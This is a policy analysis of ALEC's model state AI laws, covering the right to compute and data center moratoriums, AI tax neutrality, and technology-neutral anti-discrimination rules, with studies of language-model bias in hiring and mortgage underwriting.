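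Montana's law also requires a private organization to develop a reasonable risk management policy if it uses a "critical" AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure. When writing the policy, the organization must consider a recognized framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies this duty.

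This duty is weak. It begins only after the system is in use, and the act sets no deadline, filing requirement or penalty. It may also not cover the systems it mainly targets. A system is "critical" if it makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. In other AI laws, the term means a decision with a major effect on a person, such as one about a job, a loan or health care. Software that balances the load on a power grid makes no such decisions. A court might read the term broadly to give the duty some effect, but an operator could fairly argue that the duty does not apply.

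The enacted text does not require anyone to be able to shut a system down, but an earlier version apparently did. The title on the last page of the enrolled bill still contains the old wording next to its replacement: "requiring shutdown capabilities a risk management policy".

ALEC's model keeps Montana's limits on government but drops its one requirement for operators. It also keeps only the first compelling interest, which would allow a state to require a risk management policy.

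The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, HB 392, keeps the duty and makes it somewhat stronger.

| | Montana SB 212 | ALEC model act | Ohio HB 392, committee version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rights in the findings | Property and free expression | Property | No findings |
| Bodies under the test | State and local government, every branch | State and local government, every branch | State agencies and local governments, with the legislature exempt |
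| Test | Demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Same as Montana | Narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure | Must consider a recognized framework | No duty | Must conform to a recognized framework |
| When the policy is due | After deployment | No duty | Before deployment or within a reasonable period after it |

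The Montana and Ohio texts both cite "ISO/IEC 4200", which looks like a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. ALEC's model does not mention the standard, so Ohio's drafters probably took at least that part from Montana's law or a shared draft.

### Whom a statute can bind

The main objection to the act is that an ordinary statute cannot bind the legislature that passed it. If a state adopts ALEC's model in 2027 and passes a conflicting ban on some use of AI in 2028, courts will generally apply the later and more specific law. The ban's sponsors could also add a sentence exempting it from the act, or a finding that it is narrowly tailored. ALEC's definition of a government entity includes the state and "any branch", but a later majority can ignore this.

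The findings about constitutional rights do not solve the problem, because judges ultimately decide what the constitution means. A legislature can declare that the right to property includes a right to compute, and a court may take that declaration into account.

The act would therefore mainly limit state agencies and local governments. This reading fits the act's placement in state law. ALEC advises legislators to put it with their laws on regulatory takings by agencies, and the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) appears in a chapter called "State Agency Actions Affecting Private Property". Ohio's bill is the most explicit, since it names agencies and local governments and excludes the General Assembly.

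One supporter, Morabito (2026), told a committee in *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute* that the policy shifts the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. That is correct for agencies and towns, and would be a large change for them. Morabito also said that government would have to justify new burdens "before they can take effect", but ALEC's model contains no procedure for this. A rule would take effect on its normal date, and officials would have to defend it only if someone challenged it.

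Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute make the fullest case for these laws, writing for the State Policy Network, an association of free-market think tanks. They argue, against critics who think existing rights are enough, that an implicit right often needs explicit protection once regulators turn to a new technology. They say a written rule gives courts, agencies and future lawmakers a "clear baseline". This is a reasonable claim about politics, because opponents of a new AI bill could point to the act and ask why the bill departs from it.

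Barkley and Chinault overstate their case when they write that a right to compute would give people in Colorado "a defense" against that state's law on AI and discrimination. A right in the state constitution could override that law, but a right in a statute might not, because the law is also a statute passed by the Colorado legislature.

A test set by one statute can sometimes override another statute. The best precedent is the federal Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, an ordinary law that applies strict scrutiny to federal burdens on religious practice. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the Supreme Court relied on it to protect a small church's use of a hallucinogenic tea that an older drug statute banned. A right to compute might likewise override an older state law on AI. But the 1993 act also covers later federal statutes unless they expressly opt out, and it gives people an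 express right to raise it in court. ALEC's model has neither provision. Adding both would make the right considerably stronger, though a legislature could still exempt a new law from it.

The limit on local governments is not entirely secure either. Many state constitutions grant cities home rule, which is some power to govern themselves without the legislature's permission. Under the Ohio Supreme Court's test in *Canton v. State* (2002), a state law overrides a city's police regulations only if it does more than restrict the city's power to legislate. The main clause of HB 392 does little more than restrict that power, but the bill's risk management duty may help it in court because the duty sets a rule for people and companies.

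### Safety frameworks, AI therapy and compute reports

How the right to compute affects a rule depends heavily on whether a legislature or an agency adopts the rule. California, New York and Illinois, for example, have all enacted a duty for frontier developers to publish a safety framework. A legislature that had already passed the right to compute could still enact such a duty, because the newer statute would prevail. But if an agency created the duty by regulation, a developer could challenge it.

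The agency would first argue that publishing a document does not restrict anyone's use of a computer. This argument works for a bare duty to publish, but it is weaker if a developer may not operate its model until it has complied, since the act treats "conditions" and "permits" as government actions. The agency could then easily show a compelling interest, because preventing mass deaths surely qualifies even though it is not on ALEC's list. Proving that publication is "demonstrably necessary" would be harder, because developers could say that they already publish frameworks voluntarily, much as the video game companies pointed to their ratings. The agency's best evidence would be cases in which a company had promised a risk assessment and then released a model without it.

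Barkley and Chinault object to any rule that depends on computing power. They describe a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server, and they see California's vetoed SB 1047 as a step in that direction. They acknowledge that its thresholds were meant for the largest developers but fear that a later law could lower them. That is possible, but a later law could lower almost any threshold, including those for taxes and building permits.

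A ban on AI therapy like the one Illinois passed in 2025 would probably fail the test if the test applied. The state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids companies to offer therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and forbids professionals to let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Illinois has a strong interest in protecting people in distress from bad treatment, but a chatbot company could propose milder rules, such as clear disclosure, a procedure for users in crisis, and liability for harm.

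That argument can now draw on ALEC's model Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act, adopted in July 2026. The act combines disclosure, a liability standard and protection of health data with a voluntary safe harbor for responsible developers. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to show that these rules would protect patients less well than a ban, though the act's existence does not prove that they would protect patients equally well.

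If Illinois adopted the right to compute now, a company could argue that it overrides the state's older ban on AI therapy, as the 1993 religious freedom act overrode the drug law. If the ban were passed after the right, the company would probably lose. A licensing board that banned AI therapy by regulation would have to meet the test whichever came first.

The last example is a rule requiring developers to tell a state agency when they train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included a similar federal requirement, which President Trump revoked in 2025. Reporting does not stop anyone from computing, so the act might not apply to the rule at all. If a court did apply the test, the rule would look narrow, since few companies train models that large and reporting is much milder than licensing. Proof would again be the difficulty,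 because agencies ask for reports partly to find out whether a danger exists, but the act would require evidence of the danger before they could ask. A court that read "demonstrably necessary" strictly could prevent an agency from collecting the information it would need to justify any other rule.

### Moratoriums on data centers

The act is most likely to matter soon for data centers, because it can bind local governments most easily and many of them are trying to stop construction. Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) says a right to compute should make legislators carefully weigh proposals such as data center moratoriums.

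In Montana, the one state known to have the right to compute, the Missoula County commissioners voted unanimously on July 9, 2026, for a one-year moratorium on new and expanded data centers. It was the first such policy by any county in the state (Montana Public Radio, *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development*, 2026). A company called Krambu had applied to build a center of up to 29 megawatts at an old mill site, but the plan collapsed that week when the property owner withdrew support (Drew, *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*, 2026).

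Montana law allows a temporary moratorium like Missoula County's only in an emergency. The county cited noise, heat, air quality, water and energy use, and had to begin a study within 30 days. It can extend the moratorium once, for another year, but a county attorney explained that it cannot ban data centers permanently (Fairbanks, *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*). None of these reports mentions the Right to Compute Act, and nobody seems to have used it against the county.

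A developer who did so would first have to show that the act applies. The county could argue that it regulates land, and that a company still planning a building owns no computers there yet. The developer would have a good answer, because the definition of computational resources includes infrastructure, and the exception for nuisances from "physical datacenter infrastructure" would be pointless if the act did not cover data centers.

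The next dispute would be about that exception. Common law nuisances include unreasonable interference with a neighbor's use of land and public nuisances like the one California alleges against OpenAI. Constant noise and vibration fit well, and the word "prevent" allows the county to act before anyone suffers. Heavy demand for electricity fits poorly, because buying a lot of power is not usually a nuisance. The county's planning director called energy and water consumption the crux of the emergency, so the county would have to argue that these concerns are compelling in their own right.

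Missoula County would also have to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. Since 2021 it has confined data centers to industrial zones, required extra approval next to homes and made operators pay for new renewable power. A developer could argue that the county should add limits on noise and water and judge each project against them. The county says it needs the year-long pause to work out those limits. A court could accept a short pause for that purpose, but the county would have a harder time defending one that covers every data center regardless of size.

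Without the act, the county's case on these points would be easy. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), the Supreme Court held that zoning is valid unless it is clearly arbitrary. The right to compute would give a data center stronger protection against zoning than a warehouse or steel mill has.

Developers already have other legal arguments, and these have worked quickly when the facts favored them. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes how a developer sued Hill County, Texas, for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning authority. The commissioners dropped their moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer settled for $100,000 in legal fees. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) reports that the county replaced the moratorium with new approval procedures.

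In Chatham County, North Carolina, another company argues that it spent more than $11 million relying on a zoning permit before the county imposed its pause. Neither argument would help much against Missoula, which has the power to adopt temporary zoning and had not approved the Krambu project. Developers in that situation would benefit most from a right to compute. Hill County's retreat also suggests that a small county may give in to a large claim before a judge rules on it.

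Voter initiatives would be more vulnerable to a right-to-compute challenge than moratoriums. Residents of Montana's Butte-Silver Bow and Yellowstone counties have petitioned to require the approval of two-thirds of voters for any data center, according to Mountain Journal. Voters may refuse a project for any reason or none, so a county would struggle to show that this requirement is narrowly tailored. So far, though, the legal dispute has been over whether an initiative can regulate land use at all. Yellowstone County's lawyers doubt that it can, because the Montana Supreme Court rejected a similar initiative on wind farms. KXLF's *Butte-Silver Bow County commission votes to pursue temporary moratorium on data centers* reports that the Butte commission has asked for a draft moratorium while a case over the initiative there goes to the same court.

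Montana's legislators could have written a plainer law if they had wanted to stop local bans on data centers. The Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025) forbids local governments to keep cryptocurrency mining businesses out of industrial zones. A county can tell what that rule allows without having to guess how a judge would weigh noise, water and electricity, as it must under the Right to Compute Act.

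### Public opposition and ALEC's data center principles

ALEC is promoting the right to compute while opposition to data centers is growing rapidly. By April 2026, at least 24 local governments in Georgia and 34 in Michigan had imposed moratoriums, according to *Moratorium Nation* (2026). In the November elections, voters passed 44 of 45 local measures to restrict data centers, with an average of 77 percent in favor, according to LeRoy's *Memo to New Governors and Legislators on Effective Data Center Reform* (2026). The Ballotpedia article it links to counts 40 of 41. In the exit poll the memo cites, 76 percent of voters did not want a data center in their community. LeRoy, a longtime critic of business subsidies, wants states to require full disclosure of projects before local officials approve them.

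Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted almost 400 new data center bills in state legislatures and Congress over twelve months and found a marked shift away from attracting construction.

At its July 2026 meeting ALEC responded with a statement of principles, the Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer Accord. Its summary rejects "outright bans or moratoria" and says that large data centers should pay for the electric capacity they need, so that other customers' bills do not rise. The ALEC draft that members considered before the meeting is more specific:

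- A developer who has committed money and filed a site plan should keep the land-use rules of that date.
- The state should compensate owners when new regulations greatly reduce the value of their property.
- A project that certifies compliance with fixed standards should receive approval automatically.
- If officials miss a deadline, a completed application should count as approved.

The draft makes concessions to neighbors. Before issuing a permit, a state could require proof that a project will not harm the watershed or nearby wells, and utility regulators could set separate terms for very large customers. The rule on electricity costs addresses a real grievance but may not change many minds. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) concludes that resource use, quality of life and AI itself explain more of the opposition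 than electricity costs alone.

The draft relies on nuisance law to deal with noise, lighting and other local effects, as the Right to Compute Act does. Zoning spread in the early twentieth century partly because nuisance suits were slow and usually came after the damage. Reason Foundation would narrow the remedy further by having towns settle nuisance objections before they grant approval. It worries that a town could approve a data center, elect new officials and then declare the project a nuisance. Investors need protection from such reversals, but officials cannot always judge how loud a cooling system will be before it is running. A town that may not pause construction or act afterwards would have to get every condition right at the start.

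The accord and the act also call for different treatment of data centers. The draft accord asks states to treat them like comparable industrial or commercial buildings, which a legislature could do with an ordinary zoning law. Strict scrutiny under the act would give data centers more protection than those buildings get.

### The bills since Montana

Montana still seems to be the only state that has enacted a right to compute, and no court appears to have interpreted its law.

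New Hampshire came closest to following it in 2026. The House committee backed HB 1124 by 15 votes to 0, and the full House passed it by voice vote on March 11, according to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). At the hearing, Representative Keith Ammon, a sponsor, had an AI tool give spoken testimony. The Senate's judiciary committee then voted 5 to 0 for "interim study", and the Senate agreed on May 14. In the second year of a New Hampshire session, interim study usually ends a bill. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that the bill did not become law.

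Ammon had earlier proposed CACR 6, an amendment to the state constitution. It would have answered the main objection to the statute, because a constitutional right, unlike a statute, binds the legislature, but the House killed it. An amendment in New Hampshire needs approval from three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of the voters, which helps explain why supporters turned to an ordinary bill.

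An Ohio House committee has sent an amended version of HB 392 to the full chamber. Legislators also introduced right-to-compute bills in South Carolina (H 4657) and Virginia (HB 1521).

The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) found 12 bills in nine states by late April that would limit local authority over AI. The center, which opposes what it calls abusive preemption, classed five of them as right-to-compute bills, most of which it traced to ALEC's model. Four of the 12 had already failed.

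The total of 12 combines different kinds of bills. Three, in Georgia and Florida, would stop local governments from dealing with foreign-controlled AI systems, which mainly limits what those governments may use themselves. Two others, Illinois HB 5221 and the failed New Hampshire HB 1725, would override local AI regulation directly. That would give towns a clearer rule than the right to compute, which restricts local regulation through a legal test.

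Leslie Zellers, a lawyer at the center, criticized the idea in Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds*. Zellers said that a right to compute ends where government has "legitimate" reasons to regulate, such as protecting minors and protecting older people from scams. Those are poor examples, because ALEC's text already lists fraud and harm to minors from synthetic content as compelling interests. The word "legitimate" is more relevant, because it is the standard of rational-basis review, under which a town can act on a plausible concern about noise or water without first proving it.

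Montana's legislature meets again in early 2027 and could decide whether the act covers moratoriums like Missoula County's. Josh Slotnick, a county commissioner, has told residents to prepare for that session. He said the legislature has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done".

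## Tax neutrality for AI

The toolkit's second policy, the *Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, would forbid a state from taxing AI more heavily than other software. An advocacy group drafted the act, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025), and ALEC's members adopted it in July 2025.

A tax is discriminatory under the act if it meets any of four criteria:

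- It applies only to AI and not to equivalent digital products without AI.
- It puts a higher rate or an extra burden on AI than on equivalent software or digital content.
- It singles out AI-related activities, such as computing power, development or deployment, for treatment "not applied to comparable technology sectors".
- It classifies AI services as telecommunications when other digital services would not count as such.

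The act then prohibits five specific kinds of tax, plus any other tax that meets the definition.

| Subject | What the act forbids | What a state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A tax specifically on computing power used to develop or run AI | Charge ordinary sales tax on servers |
| Remote-only services | A sales tax that covers only AI services used online | Tax all software used online |
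| Subscriptions | An extra tax on AI subscriptions | Charge the tax on comparable software |
| Income | Taxing AI income differently from other digital income | Charge the ordinary corporate income tax |
| Telecommunications | Taxing AI services as telecommunications | Do so for all software with similar functions |

Like the Right to Compute Act, this is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could still pass an AI tax. It would do more to restrain a state's revenue department, which often has to decide how an old tax applies to a new product. For example, a tax official might classify an AI service that answers a dentist's phone as a telecommunications service, which many states tax at special rates.

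The effect on cities and counties is less certain. The findings express only "the sense of this State" that local governments shall not enact such taxes, and the prohibitions do not specify who is levying the tax. A city could argue that the legislature was only advising it not to enact them.

### Neutrality and the Internet Tax Freedom Act

A neutral tax does not change which of two competing products people buy. Suppose two design programs cost $100 each, and a customer would get $1 more value from the one with AI. If the state put a special $2 tax on the AI program, the customer would buy the other one. The customer would lose $1 of value, and the state would collect nothing from the tax. This is why economists usually prefer a low rate on many products to a high rate on a few.

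The main exception is for products that harm other people. A tax on pollution is useful because it changes what people do. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks for harms from AI that might justify taxes of this kind. ALEC's tax act has no exception for such taxes, however serious the harm, whereas the Right to Compute Act would let a state defend a restriction by proving a compelling interest.

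The closest precedent is the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Congress made permanent in 2016. It bars states from taxing internet access and from taxing online commerce more heavily than similar commerce by other means. ALEC's model applies the same kind of comparison to AI and other software. The federal act is much stronger because it binds the states, whereas a state that adopts ALEC's model is only making a rule for itself.

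Disputes over the federal act depend heavily on which services are being compared. MultiState reports that Washington State began taxing advertising services in 2025 but exempted newspapers, radio, television and billboards. A lawsuit alleges that the tax treats digital and traditional advertising unequally. Legislators in 11 states introduced 31 bills to tax digital advertising in 2026. Utah designed its new tax to avoid a similar challenge.

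ALEC's model would lead to similar arguments because it does not define "equivalent" or "comparable". The non-AI equivalent of a chatbot that drafts contracts could be a library of templates or a legal research service, or the chatbot could have no equivalent.

### A surcharge on AI subscriptions

If a state taxed all software subscriptions at 6 percent and added 2 percent for AI subscriptions, the act would allow the 6 percent tax and forbid the extra 2 percent.

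If customers in the state spend $1 billion a year on software subscriptions, including $200 million on AI, the general tax raises $60 million and the surcharge raises $4 million. A neutral tax would need a rate of 6.4 percent to raise the same $64 million, assuming nobody changes what they buy. The tax on AI subscriptions would fall from $16 million to $12.8 million, and the tax on other subscriptions would rise from $48 million to $51.2 million.

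A neutral tax is also easier to administer. Many ordinary programs now include an AI assistant, so a state with a surcharge would have to decide which programs count as AI, and sellers would relabel or split their products to avoid the surcharge. The difference between the neutral rate and the rate on AI would also shrink as AI's share of the market grew. If AI made up half the market, a neutral tax would raise the same revenue at 7 percent, only one point below the rate on AI.

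The rule is more restrictive in the many states that do not tax software used over the internet. The comparable rate there is zero, so those states could not tax AI subscriptions until they taxed other software too.

### Taxes on replacing workers

New York's A8179, an unpassed 2023 bill that Morabito offers as a warning, would have imposed a surcharge on corporations that displace employees with "machinery, artificial intelligence algorithms, or computer applications".

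ALEC's text probably does not cover this bill. The surcharge would apply to a packing machine as well as a chatbot, so it does not apply only to AI or treat AI worse than comparable technology. New York could argue that its tax is neutral among all tools that replace workers. The bill does treat machines differently from people, but ALEC's act does not compare AI with human labor.

Economists who favor taxing automation care most about that comparison. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reforms. More generous depreciation, which lets companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner, explains about half of that decline.

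Such a gap could distort a company's choice between a worker and a machine. In a simplified example, a worker will do a task for $50 after tax, while a machine's owner wants $55 after tax for the machine to do it. With a 28 percent tax on labor and a 5 percent tax on capital, an employer has to pay about $69 for the worker and $58 for the machine. The employer chooses the machine, even though the worker would accept less after tax.

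Acemoglu and colleagues would prefer to correct the rates themselves, taxing labor at about 18 percent and capital at about 27 percent. In their model, this raises employment by 4 percent and makes a separate automation tax unnecessary. If the rates cannot change, they find that a 10.15 percent automation tax would raise employment by 1.14 percent. Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15 percent. The tax helps by preventing "so-so automation", which displaces workers but barely improves productivity.

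Lawrence Katz and Eric Zwick responded in the same journal issue. Katz doubted that tax officials could tell which investments displace workers and expected companies to relabel their equipment. He also cited French evidence that automation increases employment in industries facing foreign competition. These are serious problems for a bill like A8179, because New York would have to determine which layoffs a machine had caused, and a company's headcount changes for many reasons.

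Zwick questioned the optimal rates because they depend on how strongly the supply of capital responds to taxes, and some earlier estimates of that response are about ten times as large as the model's. If capital responds that strongly, taxing it does much more economic harm. Zwick also pointed out that faster depreciation mostly postpones taxes, so the 10 percent rate may be too low. But Zwick agreed that the tax burden on capital had fallen.

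Another reply comes from the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors low taxes on investment. Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* argues that employers already deduct wages immediately, so letting them deduct machines immediately treats the two alike. This is true of the employer's deduction, but the argument leaves out the income and payroll taxes on wages, which are a large part of the gap. Watson also argues more broadly that ordinary returns on investment should go untaxed because investment eventually raises wages. Someone who accepts that argument will see the gap as good policy.

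Analysts also disagree about whether AI threatens public revenue. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor and warns that the economy could grow while the tax base shrinks. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, replies that labor's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in one year before revenue declined. It has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years.

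But a government can run short of money even while its revenue grows. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union at unchanged tax rates. In the main scenario, automation makes the economy 12 percent larger, yet deficits rise by nearly 1 percent of output because income moves from labor to more lightly taxed capital and people want more health care and education as they grow richer. If governments hold those services fixed, deficits fall by 1.5 percent of output. The result depends heavily on what voters demand, and American states have different taxes and services, so it shows only that growth alone may not solve the problem.

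### Tax breaks for data centers

States have also departed from neutrality in AI's favor. According to Brennen, state laws on data centers did little for 15 years except grant tax incentives. A common incentive exempts servers and other equipment from sales tax. If a data center buys $500 million of servers in a state with a 6 percent sales tax, the exemption saves it $30 million. A hospital that bought the same servers might have to pay the tax.

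ALEC's act almost certainly does not reach these sales-tax exemptions, although its findings say that tax policy "must remain neutral". The definition covers taxes that burden AI, and an exemption is not a tax. The only provision that might restrict a tax break is the rule that AI income "shall not be taxed differently" from other digital income. Read literally, it would forbid a lower rate as well as a higher one, so a state that gave AI companies a special discount on income tax might violate the act. The rule would not bar a sales-tax exemption, because the exemption applies to purchases and usually covers all data centers, whether or not they run AI.

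The exemptions have a respectable defense, but it supports exempting equipment for every business. Economists generally want sales taxes to fall on final consumers, because a tax on business equipment becomes part of the price of whatever the business sells, and the customer then pays sales tax on that higher price.

The act could help data centers keep tax breaks that they share with other businesses. A law of April 2026 excludes new data centers from Maine's property tax exemption for business equipment (Bloomberg Tax's *Maine Excludes Data Centers From Business Equipment Property Tax Exemption* (2026)). If Maine had already adopted ALEC's model, an operator might have argued that the state was singling out computing power. Maine could have answered that its law covers every new data center, not just those used for AI. Repealing an exemption that only data centers receive would be safer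 for a state, since it merely restores the ordinary tax.

Legislators have become much less willing to offer data center incentives as local opposition has grown. Bernard, who tracks bills for an environmental justice group, found that about 98 of 308 data center bills (32 percent) through mid-2025 offered or increased incentives, compared with about 54 of 473 (11 percent) in the 2026 legislatures. Many of those 54 tied the incentive to reducing harm, for example by reusing waste heat. Both counts include bills in Congress. Of the 47 measures adopted by the end of July 2026, nine cut existing incentives and only two increased them, both dating from April 2025.

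Some free-market analysts welcome this. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants to end all the subsidies and expects companies to build the data centers anyway, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Ending all the subsidies would be more consistently neutral than ALEC's act requires.

### The tax proposals of 2026

The best-known proposals to tax AI in 2026 were federal, and a state law cannot stop Congress from adopting them. On federal taxes, the act contains only a request that Congress forbid discriminatory ones. States could copy the proposals, so the last column of the table applies ALEC's text to a state version of each. The details come from Leddy and from Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

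| Sponsor | Proposal | Would the act forbid a state version? |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar | A tax on tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, at a rate linked to unemployment | Yes |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | A one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on companies with over $200 million in AI receipts | Probably |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity at data centers over 1 megawatt | Unclear, because it covers all large data centers |
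| Sen. Ron Wyden (draft) | A tax on data center operators' gross receipts | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Sen. Mark Warner | No new tax, but an end to immediate write-offs for AI data centers | Possibly, as different treatment of AI income |

In September, Sen. Mark Kelly proposed using technology companies' profits to address job losses (Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026)).

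Casar's proposal conflicts most directly with the act. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favor a token tax because a government could collect it where people use AI, even if the servers are abroad. That partly answers ITIF's warning that a tax on computing power would drive data centers to other countries, but not the objection that higher prices would discourage small companies from using AI. Tokens are also awkward to tax because developers decide how to divide data into them and could make each one larger.

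Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution warned members of Congress who want to tax AI that a special tax on it would slow adoption and might raise too little to reduce the national debt much. They would rather reform how capital in general is taxed. ALEC's act would leave states free to do that, since a higher corporate tax on every industry does not single out AI.

A general profits tax is poorly suited to slowing layoffs. As *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains, a company that can earn $12 million by automating or $10 million by keeping its workers will still automate after a 20 percent tax, because it would keep $9.6 million rather than $8 million. A charge on each automated task could change that decision, but the act would forbid states from imposing one on AI alone. The general tax would also collect little from the leading AI developers for now. Ramzanali notes that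 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

In January, Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group that supports ALEC's model act, reported in its *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) that no state had enacted it. None appears to have done so since, and no bill based on it seems to have attracted public notice.

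## Discrimination by AI: old law restated or new duties

Under ALEC's third model policy, the *Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act*, every ban on discrimination in a state's code applies "with full force and effect" when someone uses software or AI to break it. A landlord who may not turn tenants away for their religion also may not use a program to do so. The act adds no protected groups and does not require anyone to test a tool or tell people about it.

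Colorado took a different approach in 2024 with SB 24-205, which would have required companies to look for discrimination in their AI systems before anyone complained. The legislature repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one. Much of the argument between the two approaches is about whether people can enforce existing discrimination law when they cannot see the AI system involved.

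### The text of the model act

Legislators can write ALEC's rule as a single clause that covers the whole state code, or they can amend each civil rights chapter's definition of discrimination to include anything that would break the law "if carried out by a human actor alone". Either version mostly confirms what a court would probably decide anyway, because civil rights statutes generally prohibit a motive or a result, whatever the method. The rule would help most against an employer who claims that nobody at the company discriminated because the software made the choice.

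The "developer safe harbor" could change more. Under it, a company that designs, licenses or distributes a technology is liable only if it "intentionally engages in, directs, or knowingly assists" discrimination. The act may therefore protect companies that sell software to employers, lenders and landlords, but it gives no such protection to the businesses that use the software.

The strength of the liability shield depends on a difference in wording that ALEC may not have intended. In the act's rules of construction, the limit applies to liability "under this Act". The act creates no liability of its own, so a court could find that this limit has almost no effect. In the version for individual chapters, the limit applies to liability "under this chapter". If a state put those words in its fair employment chapter, the limit would cover every claim against a software company under that chapter,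 including claims the law now allows. That would be hard to reconcile with the act's provision leaving existing burdens of proof, defenses and remedies unchanged.

Read literally, the safe harbor in the chapter version would also cover a large retailer that writes its own screening software, because the retailer "designs" a technology. It would excuse the retailer from liability for unintentional discrimination, while a competitor that bought the same software would remain liable. A court would probably limit the protection to companies acting as suppliers, but a sponsor could settle the question by writing that limit into the bill.

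### Intent, effects and the four-fifths rule

Intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment, occurs when an employer rejects someone because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a rule's unequal effects on groups, without proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required diplomas and test scores that excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection to the jobs. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act.

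Someone could program an AI tool to discriminate on purpose, but the more common worry is disparate impact. A model trained on a company's past hires may favor people who resemble them. It can do this through clues such as the name of a college, even if it has no data on race.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 500 of the men and 300 of the women. The women's pass rate is 60 percent of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 80 percent, as evidence of disparate impact. The tool would have to pass 100 more women to reach that threshold.

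The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. If ten men and ten women applied, and five men and three women passed, the ratio would again be 0.6, but the gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same pass rates, the gap is about nine standard deviations, more than the two or so that courts usually look for. The employer can still defend the tool by proving that it measures something the job requires. If the employer does, the applicants can win by identifying an equally good method that produces a smaller gap.

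Under ALEC's act, the employer in this example would face the same claim as before if the state's law recognizes disparate impact. If it does not, or if the courts have not decided whether it does, the act would not help the women.

The software vendor did not intend the gap, so under the stronger version of the safe harbor it would be liable only for knowingly assisting. A vendor that measures the ratio and finds 0.6 knows more than one that never checks, so the safe harbor gives vendors a reason not to check. SB 24-205 had the opposite effect, because its duty of care covered reasonably foreseeable risks as well as known ones.

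### Evidence of bias in hiring and lending

Researchers usually test for bias by changing the name or stated race on an otherwise identical application. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan added names typical of Black or white men and women to more than 500 real resumes. Three language models then ranked the resumes against job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favored white-associated names in 85 percent of the tests and women's names in 11 percent. These percentages don't measure how large the preferences were.

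*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), a larger experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues, does report how large the differences were. Five models scored about 361,000 invented resumes. Women received higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men received lower ones. These differences changed a candidate's chance of passing a typical cutoff by about 1 to 3 percentage points. The two experiments agree about Black men but found opposite results for women, so the results seem to depend heavily on the model and task.

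The models in An's experiment were roughly as biased as human recruiters, judging by *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). For that study, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US employers and found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

This weakens the case for stricter rules on AI than on people. But a popular screening tool can repeat the same error at thousands of employers, while a biased recruiter affects only one employer's applicants. If 50 percent of one group and 47 percent of another pass, the ratio is 0.94, so the four-fifths rule, which has a threshold of 0.8, would not flag the disparity.

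The gaps in lending can be much bigger. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen and colleagues took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve the loan. Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. Instructing the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals. That fix is easy, but a lender would only know to apply it after measuring the problem.

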